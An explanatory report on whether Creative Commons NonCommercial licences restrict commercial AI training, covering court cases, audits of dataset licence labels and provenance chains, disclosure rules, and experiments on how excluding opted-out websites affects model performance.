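
Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the definition includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce. The condition depends on the use, not the type of user, so a company can use an NC work for a noncommercial purpose, and a university breaks the condition if it uses one mainly to make money.

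A noncommercial (NC) licence still applies when the work is only a small part of something larger. For example, a publisher can't put an NC essay in a book it sells, even if the essay fills only a few pages. An AI developer might reply that buyers of the book can still read the essay, whereas a trained model may contain no recognisable part of a textbook it was trained on.

Under another clause, the licence "does not apply" where an exception to copyright such as fair use covers what someone is doing, so they can ignore its terms even if the use is commercial. For instance, a for-profit university may link to NC course materials from a paywalled page, because linking needs no permission.

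Creative Commons' *Content mining* starts with whether the copying needs permission, because the licence is irrelevant if it doesn't. If it does, an NC licence doesn't permit primarily commercial use. Suppose a company trains a paid chatbot on an NC textbook's chapter about tides. This use is fairly clearly commercial, but it is much harder to tell whether the company needed permission, which depends on the country.

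### The condition and the EU opt-out

An NC licence is hard to read as the machine-readable reservation that ends the EU's mining exception for commercial developers, since its own text leaves copyright exceptions alone. But a site can use the licence and add a reservation, for example in robots.txt. For a commercial developer, the combinations work out like this:

| Licence | No reservation | Valid reservation |
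|---|---|---|
| CC BY | The exception permits training | The licence permits training |
| CC BY-NC | The exception permits training | The developer needs separate permission |

The table is based on the assumption that the mining exception covers training, which a Munich court has partly rejected. If the exception does cover training, reserving rights in a CC BY textbook has little effect, because the developer loses the exception but can still rely on the licence, which permits commercial mining. The NC condition therefore matters most on sites that have also reserved their rights. Even there, a hobbyist who trains a model for noncommercial purposes can rely on the licence.

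In the United States, an NC licence matters only if training is not fair use. If courts end up rejecting fair use for commercial training, which they have not yet done, developers could keep using CC BY text but not NC text.

### Creative Commons' guidance on training

Creative Commons gives developers two kinds of advice, and the cautious kind is for those who want to follow the licences whether or not the law requires it. Under that advice, if a model is trained on works under a noncommercial licence, every stage from copying the data to sharing the trained model must be free of commercial gain. Creative Commons says this advice will probably lead people to do more than either copyright law or the licences require.

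Its legal analysis is narrower. The noncommercial (NC) condition applies to every use that needs permission, including copies a company makes in private. Attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation. If a developer never publishes its corpus, NC may be the only one of the four conditions that has any effect.

Creative Commons also advises authors against choosing a stricter licence just to keep AI developers away. Its *CC License Guidance* warns that doing so may limit reuse by people without preventing use by AI, and that the only sure way to prevent AI use is not to share the work at all. This advice is about how well a stricter licence works in practice, and it doesn't mean that the NC condition permits commercial training when permission is needed.

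Creative Commons wrote the licences, but it isn't a party to them and its reading doesn't bind a court. It also supports, in principle, broad use of copyright works to train AI in the public interest. Still, its legal analysis follows the wording of the licences closely.

Some sites add their own wording, such as OpenStax's notice against AI training, which, read literally, also covers noncommercial projects that the NC licence allows. Creative Commons says a website's own explanations of "noncommercial" never become part of the licence, and it strongly discourages statements that take back what the licence permits.

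### Two copy shops and a radio station

Great Minds, an American nonprofit, sells a printed maths curriculum called Eureka Math and also releases the files for free under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. School districts took the files to FedEx shops and paid for copies. Great Minds sued FedEx, arguing that a shop making a profit on the copies needed a paid licence. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018). It held that the schools' own use was noncommercial and that they could have their staff make the copies or hire a shop to do it. The court added that a copyright holder who wants to forbid hiring a shop must say so in the licence.

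Great Minds then lost a similar California case in the Ninth Circuit, *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc* (2019). Office Depot had gone further than FedEx, according to extracts of the opinion in Borel (2019), *Copyright Infringement*. Its sales representatives advertised its copying services to schools that used Eureka Math. It had also agreed to pay royalties, then stopped after a trial court ruled for FedEx. The appeals court still treated the copying as the schools' own use.

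By analogy, a university may pay a cloud company to train a research model on NC textbooks, even though the company profits from the job. Creative Commons' *U.S. Appellate Court Enforces CC's Interpretation of NonCommercial* explains that this protection is limited to businesses that act solely on behalf of noncommercial users, and not for their own commercial gain. A cloud company that kept the textbooks to train its own model would lose this protection.

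A teacher who pastes an NC chapter into a paid chatbot and asks for a summary is also in much the same position as the schools, because the chatbot company handles the text on her instructions. Training is different because the company copies the chapter for its own purposes, before any teacher has asked for anything. The New York court relied on a similar distinction when it noted that FedEx sold a copying service, not ready-made copies of the curriculum.

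These rulings are less helpful on what counts as commercial. FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and that the licence would not cover it if FedEx needed a licence of its own. Nobody disputed the same point in the Office Depot case. FedEx also chose not to argue fair use. The courts therefore did not decide what counts as commercial or whether the copying was fair use, the two questions that matter most for AI training.

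In the German case, a photographer had put a photo of a demonstration on Flickr under CC BY-NC 2.0, an older version of the licence. Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, used it to illustrate an online article. In March 2014 a Cologne court ruled that "noncommercial" meant purely private use, so a broadcaster's website could not qualify. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, objected that this contradicted the licence's own definition.

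The appeal court, OLG Köln (2014), overturned that reading in October. It held that the test applies to the specific use, so Deutschlandradio's nonprofit status did not make everything it did noncommercial. But the judges could not clearly determine whether this use was commercial. They mentioned a Creative Commons survey in which people placed government organisations' activities at 65 to 75 on a scale where 100 meant definitely commercial. Under German law, unclear standard terms are interpreted against the side that chose them, in this case the photographer. The broadcaster therefore won on this point, at least for a use that brought it no direct financial benefit.

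In a German court, then, an AI developer would probably win a borderline case, but a company that sells subscriptions to its model is hardly that. Such a company would also have trouble relying on the court's view of damages. The judges valued Deutschlandradio's use at zero because the photographer charged nothing for noncommercial use. That reasoning doesn't apply to a commercial developer, especially if the author sells commercial licences, which an NC licence allows the author to do.

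### Training stage by stage

A developer does several different things with an NC chapter, and not all of them need permission.

| Stage | Is permission needed? | What would make it commercial? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the chapter into a corpus | Usually, unless an exception applies | Collecting it for a paid product |
| Training | Usually, if training makes further copies and no exception applies | Training a model in order to sell access |
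| Releasing the weights | Only if they contain protected text | Selling them, or using them to win customers |
| Selling answers | Only if an answer reproduces protected text | Charging users |

The noncommercial condition applies most clearly to the first two stages. The definition depends on what a use is intended for, so a company that copies the chapter to build a paid chatbot has used it commercially even before the chatbot has any customers.

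The noncommercial (NC) condition applies less strongly to the model itself. Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, analyse the question for share-alike conditions under EU law and describe a trained model as "merely a giant collection of data points and vectors". Copyright gives an author no control over the model's distribution unless protected parts of the work survive in the model. The same argument applies to NC, because both conditions depend on copyright.

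A model sometimes retains protected parts of a work, as when it memorises a passage and can reproduce it. Creative Commons says the only way to detect this at present is to find outputs that closely resemble the original. An author would therefore need to get the chatbot to produce something close to the tides chapter. A correct explanation of tides in other words wouldn't show that the model had retained protected parts, since copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas.

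In the EU and a few other countries, copying most of a large site may also involve a separate right that protects databases. CC BY-NC 4.0 licenses this right too, but only for noncommercial use.

### Free models, university models, datasets and paid research

A company that trains a model on NC textbooks and gives the model away may still breach the noncommercial condition, because "commercial advantage" is broader than payment. The Cologne court quoted a Creative Commons booklet that treated a picture on a private company's website as clearly commercial, and the court remarked that this applied even if visitors paid nothing. The same reasoning suggests that releasing an open-weight model to draw developers to a company's cloud service is a commercial use. The company's researchers would have a better argument if they released a small model alongside a scientific paper, with no product in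 view. Working for a company doesn't rule out that argument. A court would need evidence of the company's aims, such as internal plans.

A university might train a model on NC textbooks for research, then sell it two years later to a company that sells access. The university's copying would have been noncommercial when it happened, and nothing in the definition would make it commercial afterwards. The company wouldn't have copied the textbooks, except for any passages the model memorised. An author's NC book could therefore be used to train a commercial product without giving the author an obvious claim against anyone. The answer would probably change if the company had commissioned the model from the start. If a copy shop's work for a school counts as the school's noncommercial use, a university's work for a company could likewise count as the company's commercial use. The company would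 also need its own permission if it copied the textbooks again to train the model further.

A nonprofit that publishes a free dataset of NC pages can probably meet the noncommercial condition itself, but it can't permit others to use the pages commercially. Under the licence, everyone who receives the work gets an offer directly from the author for noncommercial use only. A firm that downloads the dataset to build a product still needs an exception or separate permission. If the nonprofit labels the dataset as free for commercial use, it promises permission that only the authors can grant, and the firm may never learn of the NC condition.

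The Hamburg ruling in LAION's favour only weakly supports the nonprofit, because the court applied the EU's research exception, which doesn't use the licence's definition of noncommercial.

A mislabelled dataset could cause developers legal trouble in the EU too. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that if a dataset's publisher ignores a share-alike condition, developers who use it might lose the lawful access that the mining exceptions require. A dataset published in breach of an NC condition seems to raise the same problem. Courts are still working out what lawful access means, so this is not settled.

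Finally, a lab may charge for a product only to pay for its computers. If the product runs on the model trained on NC text, breaking even is a poor defence. The Cologne judges read the Creative Commons booklet to mean that noncommercial isn't the same as nonprofit, because a fee that only covers costs is still payment. The lab's position is much better if it earns its money from unrelated consulting and uses the model purely for research, since the money doesn't come from using the work. Deutschlandradio is a fairly close parallel. It was funded by a compulsory fee that the court regarded as payment for its programmes, yet the court allowed its use of the photo because the terms were unclear. A court outside Germany might not give a lab the same benefit of the doubt.

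### Attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives

Every Creative Commons licence requires attribution, but only from people who share the work. A company that trains in private and releases nothing doesn't have to credit anyone. If it publishes the corpus, it must keep any names, copyright notices and source links the authors supplied, in any way reasonable for the medium. For a trained model, Creative Commons suggests that a link to the dataset's source could be enough. When software retrieves a page to answer a question, Creative Commons would ideally like the answer to include a credit.

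The Deutschlandradio case shows how strictly a court can apply the attribution rules. The broadcaster had credited the photographer under the picture and linked to the licence. But it had cropped the photo, which cut off his name in the corner, and hadn't mentioned the crop. For this it lost its permission and the case, although its use was noncommercial. Corpus builders do something similar when their filters strip page footers, which often contain copyright notices. Version 4.0 of the licence is more flexible than the version in that case, since it lets people meet the attribution rules in any reasonable manner. But a university that satisfies the NC condition could still break the licence by publishing a corpus without any credits.

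Share-alike covers only adaptations, so it applies to a model only if the model counts as an adaptation. Szkalej and Senftleben think it usually doesn't. They see a stronger case for applying share-alike to curated datasets that contain the works, and to answers that reproduce protected parts of them.

Many volunteers would like share-alike to cover models as well, but then licences could conflict. Wikipedia's licence requires adaptations to carry CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, while the licence of a CC BY-NC-SA textbook requires adaptations to carry a licence that forbids it. If a model were an adaptation of both, its developer couldn't release it without breaking one of the licences.

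Szkalej and Senftleben propose a different way to extend share-alike in the EU. Authors would first opt out of the commercial mining exception, then offer permission to train under a new licence. In return, the developer would have to release the model on share-alike terms and make its users accept the same terms for their outputs. These obligations would be contractual, so they would apply whether or not any protected text survived in the model. Szkalej and Senftleben concede that this would work only if developers wanted the material badly enough. A developer with other sources of text could leave it out.

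According to Creative Commons' guide to content mining, no-derivatives (ND) licences let people make adaptations as long as they don't share them, and CC BY-ND permits commercial mining. A company could therefore train a paid model on a CC BY-ND textbook without breaking the licence, provided the model's answers didn't reproduce protected parts of the book in altered form. An author who chose ND to keep a book out of commercial AI would have been better off with NC. As a precaution, Creative Commons still advises leaving ND works out of training data entirely.

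### The arguments for and against

The argument that NC excludes commercial training has four premises:

1. Training copies the work in a way that copyright law controls.
2. No exception permits that copying.
3. The developer's only remaining permission is the licence, which covers noncommercial purposes.
4. Training a model for a paid product is primarily commercial.

Most of these premises are solid, but the premise that no exception applies is weak. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) reports that courts and policymakers have largely accepted that training involves reproductions, though they still debate what kind of copies these are and what legal effect they have. The licence's permissions are clear, and it is hard to see what a company that sells access to its model could mainly be seeking other than commercial gain.

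The opposing argument is that the licence doesn't apply where a copyright exception does, and that such an exception covers training even for a commercial product. The first premise is in the licence's text, so nearly all the disagreement is about the second.

Developers who lose on the exception could still argue about the word "primarily". They might say that they copied the chapter to teach a model general patterns of language, and that the money comes later, from a product to which the chapter contributed almost nothing. This argument is much weaker, because Creative Commons' example of the essay in a commercial book suggests that a use can be commercial even when the work contributes little, and few companies collect a corpus without a product in mind.

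Neither the EU nor the United States has a binding answer yet on whether copyright exceptions cover AI training. US fair use decisions so far have involved books and legal summaries whose owners wanted to be paid. Publishers of free textbooks may find it harder to show that a model damaged their market, unless they also sell printed copies, as Great Minds does.

The three cases about the NC condition also leave open whether training for a paid product is primarily commercial, because FedEx conceded the point about its own copying and the Cologne court decided on the basis of doubt. If courts reject the exception, companies that sell their models will probably have little left to argue, and the harder lawsuits would be over models given away for free.

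## What do audits of training data find?

Auditors have found that datasets usually have no licence label on the sites that host them, and that restrictions tend to disappear as people copy and combine datasets. A developer who wants to keep noncommercial work out of a paid product therefore often can't do the quickest check, which is to read the label. Outsiders can't check the licences of the data used to train most leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish that data.

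### Tracing a dataset to its sources

A provenance audit traces a dataset back to the people who made it and the material they used. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that also ran the 2024 website audit, developed a procedure for this, which Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. An annotator first collects every licence reported for a dataset in its paper and on GitHub (where programmers publish code), Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The annotator then looks for a licence that the dataset's creators gave to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. If the data has several licences, the strictest one applies. Finally, the annotator compares the result with the licence label on each site.

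Suppose a researcher takes the tides chapter from a noncommercial textbook, writes 500 questions and answers about it, and publishes them with a small program that loads the file. Other people then pass the dataset on:

| Where the data appears | Licence shown | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The textbook | CC BY-NC-SA | The publisher |
| The researcher's paper | CC BY-NC-SA, for the questions | The researcher |
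| The researcher's GitHub page | MIT, for the program | The researcher |
| A copy on Hugging Face | MIT | Someone who took the program's licence for the data's |
| A collection of 200 datasets | Apache 2.0 | The person who compiled it |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which allow commercial use as long as people keep the licence text and notices. A developer who finds the collection sees only Apache 2.0, while an auditor who traces it back up the table to the paper records a noncommercial licence. Mahari and colleagues think this confusion between code and data explains many of the overly permissive labels they found.

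Different rights can also apply to different parts of a dataset. SQuAD, a well-known test of reading comprehension, combines excerpts from 539 Wikipedia articles with more than 100,000 questions written by paid workers. Its creators can license the questions, but the Wikipedia text keeps its own licence. The initiative's first audit recorded the licences that dataset creators had chosen, and a later one added the terms of the underlying sources.

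### Missing and wrong labels

The first audit covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good answers. They are much smaller than web corpora such as C4, and people usually make them specifically for AI.

On each of the three hosting sites, between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence label. After tracing the datasets, Mahari and colleagues still could not find a licence for 31%. They also report that the labels were too permissive for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code.

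These figures need some unpacking, because "too permissive" includes blank labels on restricted datasets. The counts for Hugging Face show how the errors divide:

| Licence the auditors found | Datasets | Labelled for commercial use | No label | Labelled noncommercial or academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows commercial use | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| None | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Noncommercial or academic only | 432 | 122 | 217 | 93 |

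About 7% of the datasets (122) were labelled as commercially usable despite having a restrictive licence. Restricted datasets were more likely to be mislabelled this way than to be correctly labelled as restricted. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as commercially usable, the auditors could confirm only 176.

Blank labels cause the opposite problem. A cautious developer who skipped every unlabelled dataset would have lost 677 whose creators allowed commercial use.

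### What the noncommercial datasets contain

The restricted datasets were more varied than the commercially usable ones. On average they covered 3.4 kinds of task, compared with 1.7, and drew on 4.2 sources, compared with 1.6. Restrictions were most common on creative writing, brainstorming, explanations, and logic and maths problems. The commercially usable datasets leaned towards translation, classification and short answers.

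Example answers in the restricted datasets were also much longer. The paper gives two different averages for them, 677 and 1,581 characters, but even the lower one is more than six times the average of 103 for commercially usable datasets.

Text generated by AI models appeared in 45.5% of the restricted datasets, compared with 12.8% of the commercially usable ones. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use as a noncommercial licence because they forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Those terms made up 12.3% of all licences recorded. Much of what a compliant developer would lose was therefore chatbot output, rather than material that people had chosen to license for noncommercial use. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's terms may not bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

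In 2023, 61% of new datasets were restricted, up from an average of 20% in earlier years. The spread of chatbot-written datasets probably also explains much of this jump.

Licence terms also varied by language. Of the programming datasets, 78% allowed commercial use, since their creators can filter GitHub for permissive licences. More than 35% of the datasets in the Turkic, Sino-Tibetan, Japonic and Indo-European language families were restricted.

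### Restrictions in the original sources

The initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the websites and AI models that had supplied its content. It measured volume in tokens for text and in hours for speech and video.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
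| Datasets audited | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Share of datasets with a noncommercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Share of volume with a noncommercial licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Share of volume with a noncommercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |

The researchers assigned source terms to whole datasets, so one restricted source can mark every token in a dataset as restricted. The 99.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that the writers of nearly all this text refused commercial use. By the researchers' count, encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens, and Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use. The restrictions on text often came from the terms of OpenAI and other AI companies.

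YouTube was the main cause of restrictions on speech and video data, since it supplied about 70% of the hours in each. Its terms prohibit outsiders from crawling the site, even when the uploader chose an open licence. A teacher who wants anyone to reuse her recorded lectures therefore can't give a developer permission to collect them from YouTube.

### Following licences through a chain

Datasets are often made from other datasets, so checking only a dataset's immediate source may miss a restriction further back. Kim, Sohn and colleagues at LG AI Research built software that traces each dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources, until it finds no more (*Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, 2025). Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still seemed to allow it after this check.

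The scoring is deliberately cautious. For each type of legal risk, including privacy and known disputes as well as licences, a dataset gets the worst score found anywhere in its ancestry. The other 2,247 datasets are therefore too risky by LG's method, but this doesn't show that anyone infringed copyright.

LG's researchers also tested whether people could do this work by hand. On 216 datasets, legal experts' lists of sources overlapped with an agreed answer by 64% on average, compared with 81% for the software's lists. LG designed both the software and the test, so the exact gap deserves some doubt, but lawyers plausibly miss some sources when a dataset has hundreds of them.

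In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada followed licences further, from datasets to models and then to the applications that use them. They found that only 20.7% of noncommercial datasets led to a model with a noncommercial licence. From model to application, 6.7% of noncommercial licences were kept, and most of the rest became permissive.

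Under the team's rules, 35.5% of the links between models and applications violated the model's licence, compared with 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules. Most of the difference comes from licences written specially for AI models, which the Commission's rules don't cover. Estimates of how much AI software breaks its licences therefore depend heavily on which rules researchers use.

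The team's larger follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model and an application. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every restrictive type survived in fewer than 7%. Developers declared that 89 models were trained on wukong100m, a dataset whose licence prohibits commercial use and adaptations, and none of those models kept the restrictions. Wikipedia's dataset, which has a share-alike licence, started 4,849 chains, of which 86 preserved its terms to the end.

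A missing label doesn't always mean that someone has breached a licence, however. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that a model usually doesn't count as an adaptation of its training data. If they are right, Wikipedia's share-alike condition usually doesn't pass to the model. An application's label may also describe only its own code. A programmer can put an MIT licence on an app that calls a model licensed only for noncommercial use, and the model's licence still applies. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels, not legal status. Their results are strong evidence that licence information gets lost, and the next developer in the chain needs that information to comply.

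Just 10% of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence had trained on a dataset with none. Clarifying the rights to a fairly small group of popular datasets would therefore fix a large part of the problem. But the study can't cover every model, because only 7.1% of those on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

Credit also gets lost along these chains, even where commercial use is allowed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) looked for the documents that permissive licences require. Of the datasets labelled permissive, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets with complete documentation, only 28% kept the dataset's copyright notice.

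### When the original label is wrong

Tracing a dataset's licence label back to its origin doesn't prove that the licence was valid. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books copied from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence, but whoever attached that licence had no permission from the authors. A Danish rightholders' group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

Mahari and colleagues warn that the licences they recorded are self-reported, and that dataset creators may not own what they license. In the tides example, the researcher could have put the whole dataset under CC BY by mistake. An auditor who checked only that licence would have approved the dataset for commercial use.

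Auditors also disagree about datasets with no licence. Mahari and colleagues suggest that developers can often treat them as commercially usable, depending on the developer's country and appetite for risk, because the creators imposed no conditions. Jewitt and colleagues assume that the creators have kept all their rights, which is closer to how copyright works. Mahari and colleagues' view also fits awkwardly with their own argument that American fair use is less likely to cover datasets made specifically for training.

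### Refusals in an image dataset

Licences are only one way to refuse, so *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, by another group of researchers, looks for several kinds of signal in a subset of English-language samples from the same dataset. The dataset, CommonPool, lists 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, extracted from Common Crawl's copies of web pages.

| Signal | Samples checked | Share with the signal |
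|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption | 47.7 million | 0.21% |
| Copyright notice in text visible in the image | 47.7 million | 0.08% |
| Copyright field in the image file's metadata | 47.7 million | 2.28% |
| Any of these three | 47.7 million | 2.55% |
| Watermark | 955, by hand | 11.1% |
| Terms of service that ban scraping | Samples from the 50 largest domains | 60% |

Extrapolating to the full dataset gives about 122 million samples with at least one of the three kinds of copyright notice. A notice only claims ownership, and many cameras and editing programs can fill in the metadata field automatically, so these notices aren't necessarily refusals. The different notices rarely appeared on the same image, so a developer who checked only captions would have missed most of them. Automatic watermark detectors were little help because they often mistook ordinary text in a picture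 for a watermark.

The terms behind the 60% figure are closer to a refusal, but only 3.2% of the samples came from sites whose terms mentioned AI. The other 57.1% fell under general bans on scraping. Some of those terms may also belong to the wrong company, because CommonPool lists the address of each image file but not the page where the image appeared. Nearly half of the samples from the largest domains came from hosting or delivery companies, and you can't tell what a photographer wants from the terms of Amazon's storage service.

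CommonPool also misses later opt-outs. In the smaller of the two subsets, about 314,000 samples came from hosts that completely barred CCBot, although that crawler respects robots.txt. The researchers suspect the owners added these bans after the crawl. The bans may also never have applied, because CCBot fetched the web page and CommonPool's creators downloaded the image themselves, often from a different host.

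Under either explanation, a new ban doesn't remove an address from CommonPool's list. Everyone who uses CommonPool downloads the images again, and the download tool doesn't use the name of an AI crawler by default, so a rule against GPTBot or CCBot doesn't cover it.

Because the images stay on their original hosts, owners can delete an image or block its download, an option they lack with text corpora. About 23% of the images were already unavailable when the researchers tried to fetch them. The download tool could also check each host's current robots.txt for a refusal of AI training before fetching anything.

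### What outsiders can learn about closed models

All these audits use public datasets. For a model such as ChatGPT, outsiders have to rely mainly on company disclosures, evidence from lawsuits and the model's output.

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, companies must publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Under the official template, most companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. If a company had used C4's 15.9 million domains, its list would contain about 1.6 million names and still leave out most small sites. The list also wouldn't show which pages the company used from each site.

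California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires less detail about websites. Developers of generative AI must post a general summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted work, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They don't have to list domains, so a site owner may learn only that a company trained on public web pages.

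The best measure of what companies disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern training data. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

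IBM scored 95, so commercial developers can evidently disclose a great deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered open-weight models but averaged 30.

The index can't show whether the new laws have helped. It scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which came out before the EU's duty began, and it appeared a month before California's law took effect.

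Even a complete list of sources wouldn't prove that a model had learned from a particular page. For example, the developer's filters may have removed an article about tides before training. If they kept it, the model's explanation of tides could still depend more on thousands of other pages on the subject.

An invented detail, like the ones Seiden and colleagues planted on their test websites, would be better evidence. If the article mentions a fictional harbour and a model names it without searching the web, the training data almost certainly included the article or a copy of it. If the model doesn't name the harbour, the owner learns very little, because models can't reproduce most of the text they trained on.

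## How does training only on permitted data change a model?

A small model trained only on sites that allow AI training performs about as well on general tests as one trained without that restriction. It does worse in a few areas, most clearly in medicine. Nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), so the effect on those models is unknown.

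Researchers use "permitted" in two senses. Some teams start with ordinary web pages and drop the sites that have opted out. Others collect only text that is out of copyright or has a licence allowing any use. A page can be permitted in one sense but not the other. For example, Stack Exchange posts have a free licence, so both big openly licensed corpora include them, but a team that follows robots.txt leaves the site out.

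### The data compliance gap

The data compliance gap compares two models that differ only in their training data:

gap = score with all the data − score with permitted data only

If the first model scores 60 and the second scores 57, the gap is 3 points. A negative gap means the model with less data did better. The gap can vary with the test, model size and training length.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and measured the gap on FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational pages. They used robots.txt files as of January 2025 to drop pages that were off limits to all crawlers or to AI crawlers on a list of 11. This removed 8% of the tokens, slightly more than the 5 to 7% that the 2024 audit found.

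The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. For one model, they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training data | Average of ten tests | MMLU (exam questions) | WinoGrande (working out who or what a word refers to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
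| Without opted-out sites or news | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The gap is −0.3 points, so the model trained on less data did slightly better. That advantage comes entirely from WinoGrande. On the other nine tests, the average is 41.4 with all the data and 41.1 without the opted-out sites, a gap of +0.3. Differences this small could easily be chance.

The gap is small partly because the filter barely changed the mix of text. The share of news and science fell a little and the share of personal blogs rose. Much of the refused text also survived elsewhere. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with New York Times articles made up 0.354% of the full corpus and still made up 0.267% of the filtered one, largely because other sites had republished the articles. The experiment therefore measures the effect of obeying robots.txt, which is less drastic than losing everything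 the refusing publishers wrote.

### Losses in medicine and structured facts

Some results were worse than the average suggests. On a set of factual questions called Pinocchio, the model trained without the opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases. It also did worse on statements that people had altered to mislead models.

To study individual subjects, Fan and colleagues used a method that needs less compute. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on a final 100 billion, with or without the sites on one subject that had refused permission. When they added back nine medical sites, including WebMD and JAMA Network, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on health and science facts rose from 44.5 to 46.9.

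Adding back news or maths sites instead changed those two scores by between −0.2 and +1.1 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The medical gains are only slightly larger, and in a shorter run the biomedical score didn't rise. The medical sites also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites, so the test doesn't show that a page about medicine is more useful for training than a page of news.

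### Why small models may hide the loss

These models scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% because each question has four options. They scored between 20% and 21% on another of the ten tests, which has five options, so guessing gives 20%. A model that has learned so little about a subject can't lose much when a developer removes pages about it.

Larger models remember more of what they read, so they have more knowledge to lose when sites are excluded from training. Fan and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. Their own model got 28.9% right after training on all the data and 27.5% after training without the opted-out sites. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, which didn't, got 89.8%.

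The result also depends on the corpus and the date. FineWeb-Edu leaves out most of the web's chat, fiction and everyday advice, so tests using it can't show how much refusals hurt models in those areas. The robots.txt files are from January 2025, and Fan and colleagues say the gap might widen as more site owners opt out. They also couldn't properly test mathematical or scientific reasoning, because models this small can barely do either.

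### Apertus, a larger model that respects opt-outs

Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first generation has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Its developers applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to web pages collected between 2013 and 2024 (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). If a newspaper first barred AI crawlers in 2023, this filter also excluded its articles from 2015. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

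The filter missed some refusals. The team checked only the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, so a refusal on a smaller site had no effect. Neither did one that appeared only in a site's terms of service. The team also treated a site as usable if its robots.txt file wasn't available.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download but whose training data is secret. Llama 3.1 is the closest match because Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion tokens.

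| Model before chat training | General language | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model beats Llama on factual knowledge, where most of the tests cover regional or cultural facts, many of them in other languages. The larger model matches Llama on general language but scores almost 8 points lower on factual knowledge and nearly 11 points lower on MMLU.

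The models differ in much more than permission, so these differences aren't data compliance gaps. Apertus spent about 40% of its training text on languages other than English, and its developers used a training method that discourages word-for-word memorisation. OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data, scores 71.9 on MMLU with less than half as many parameters as Apertus 70B, so openness itself is unlikely to be the problem. The missing 8% of English text would have to be extraordinarily valuable to explain a gap of 11 points. Still, the larger Apertus gained less from its size than models usually do, and a shortage of specialist text could be part of the reason. Measuring the effect of the missing text would require a second Apertus 70B, trained the same way but with the refused sites included.

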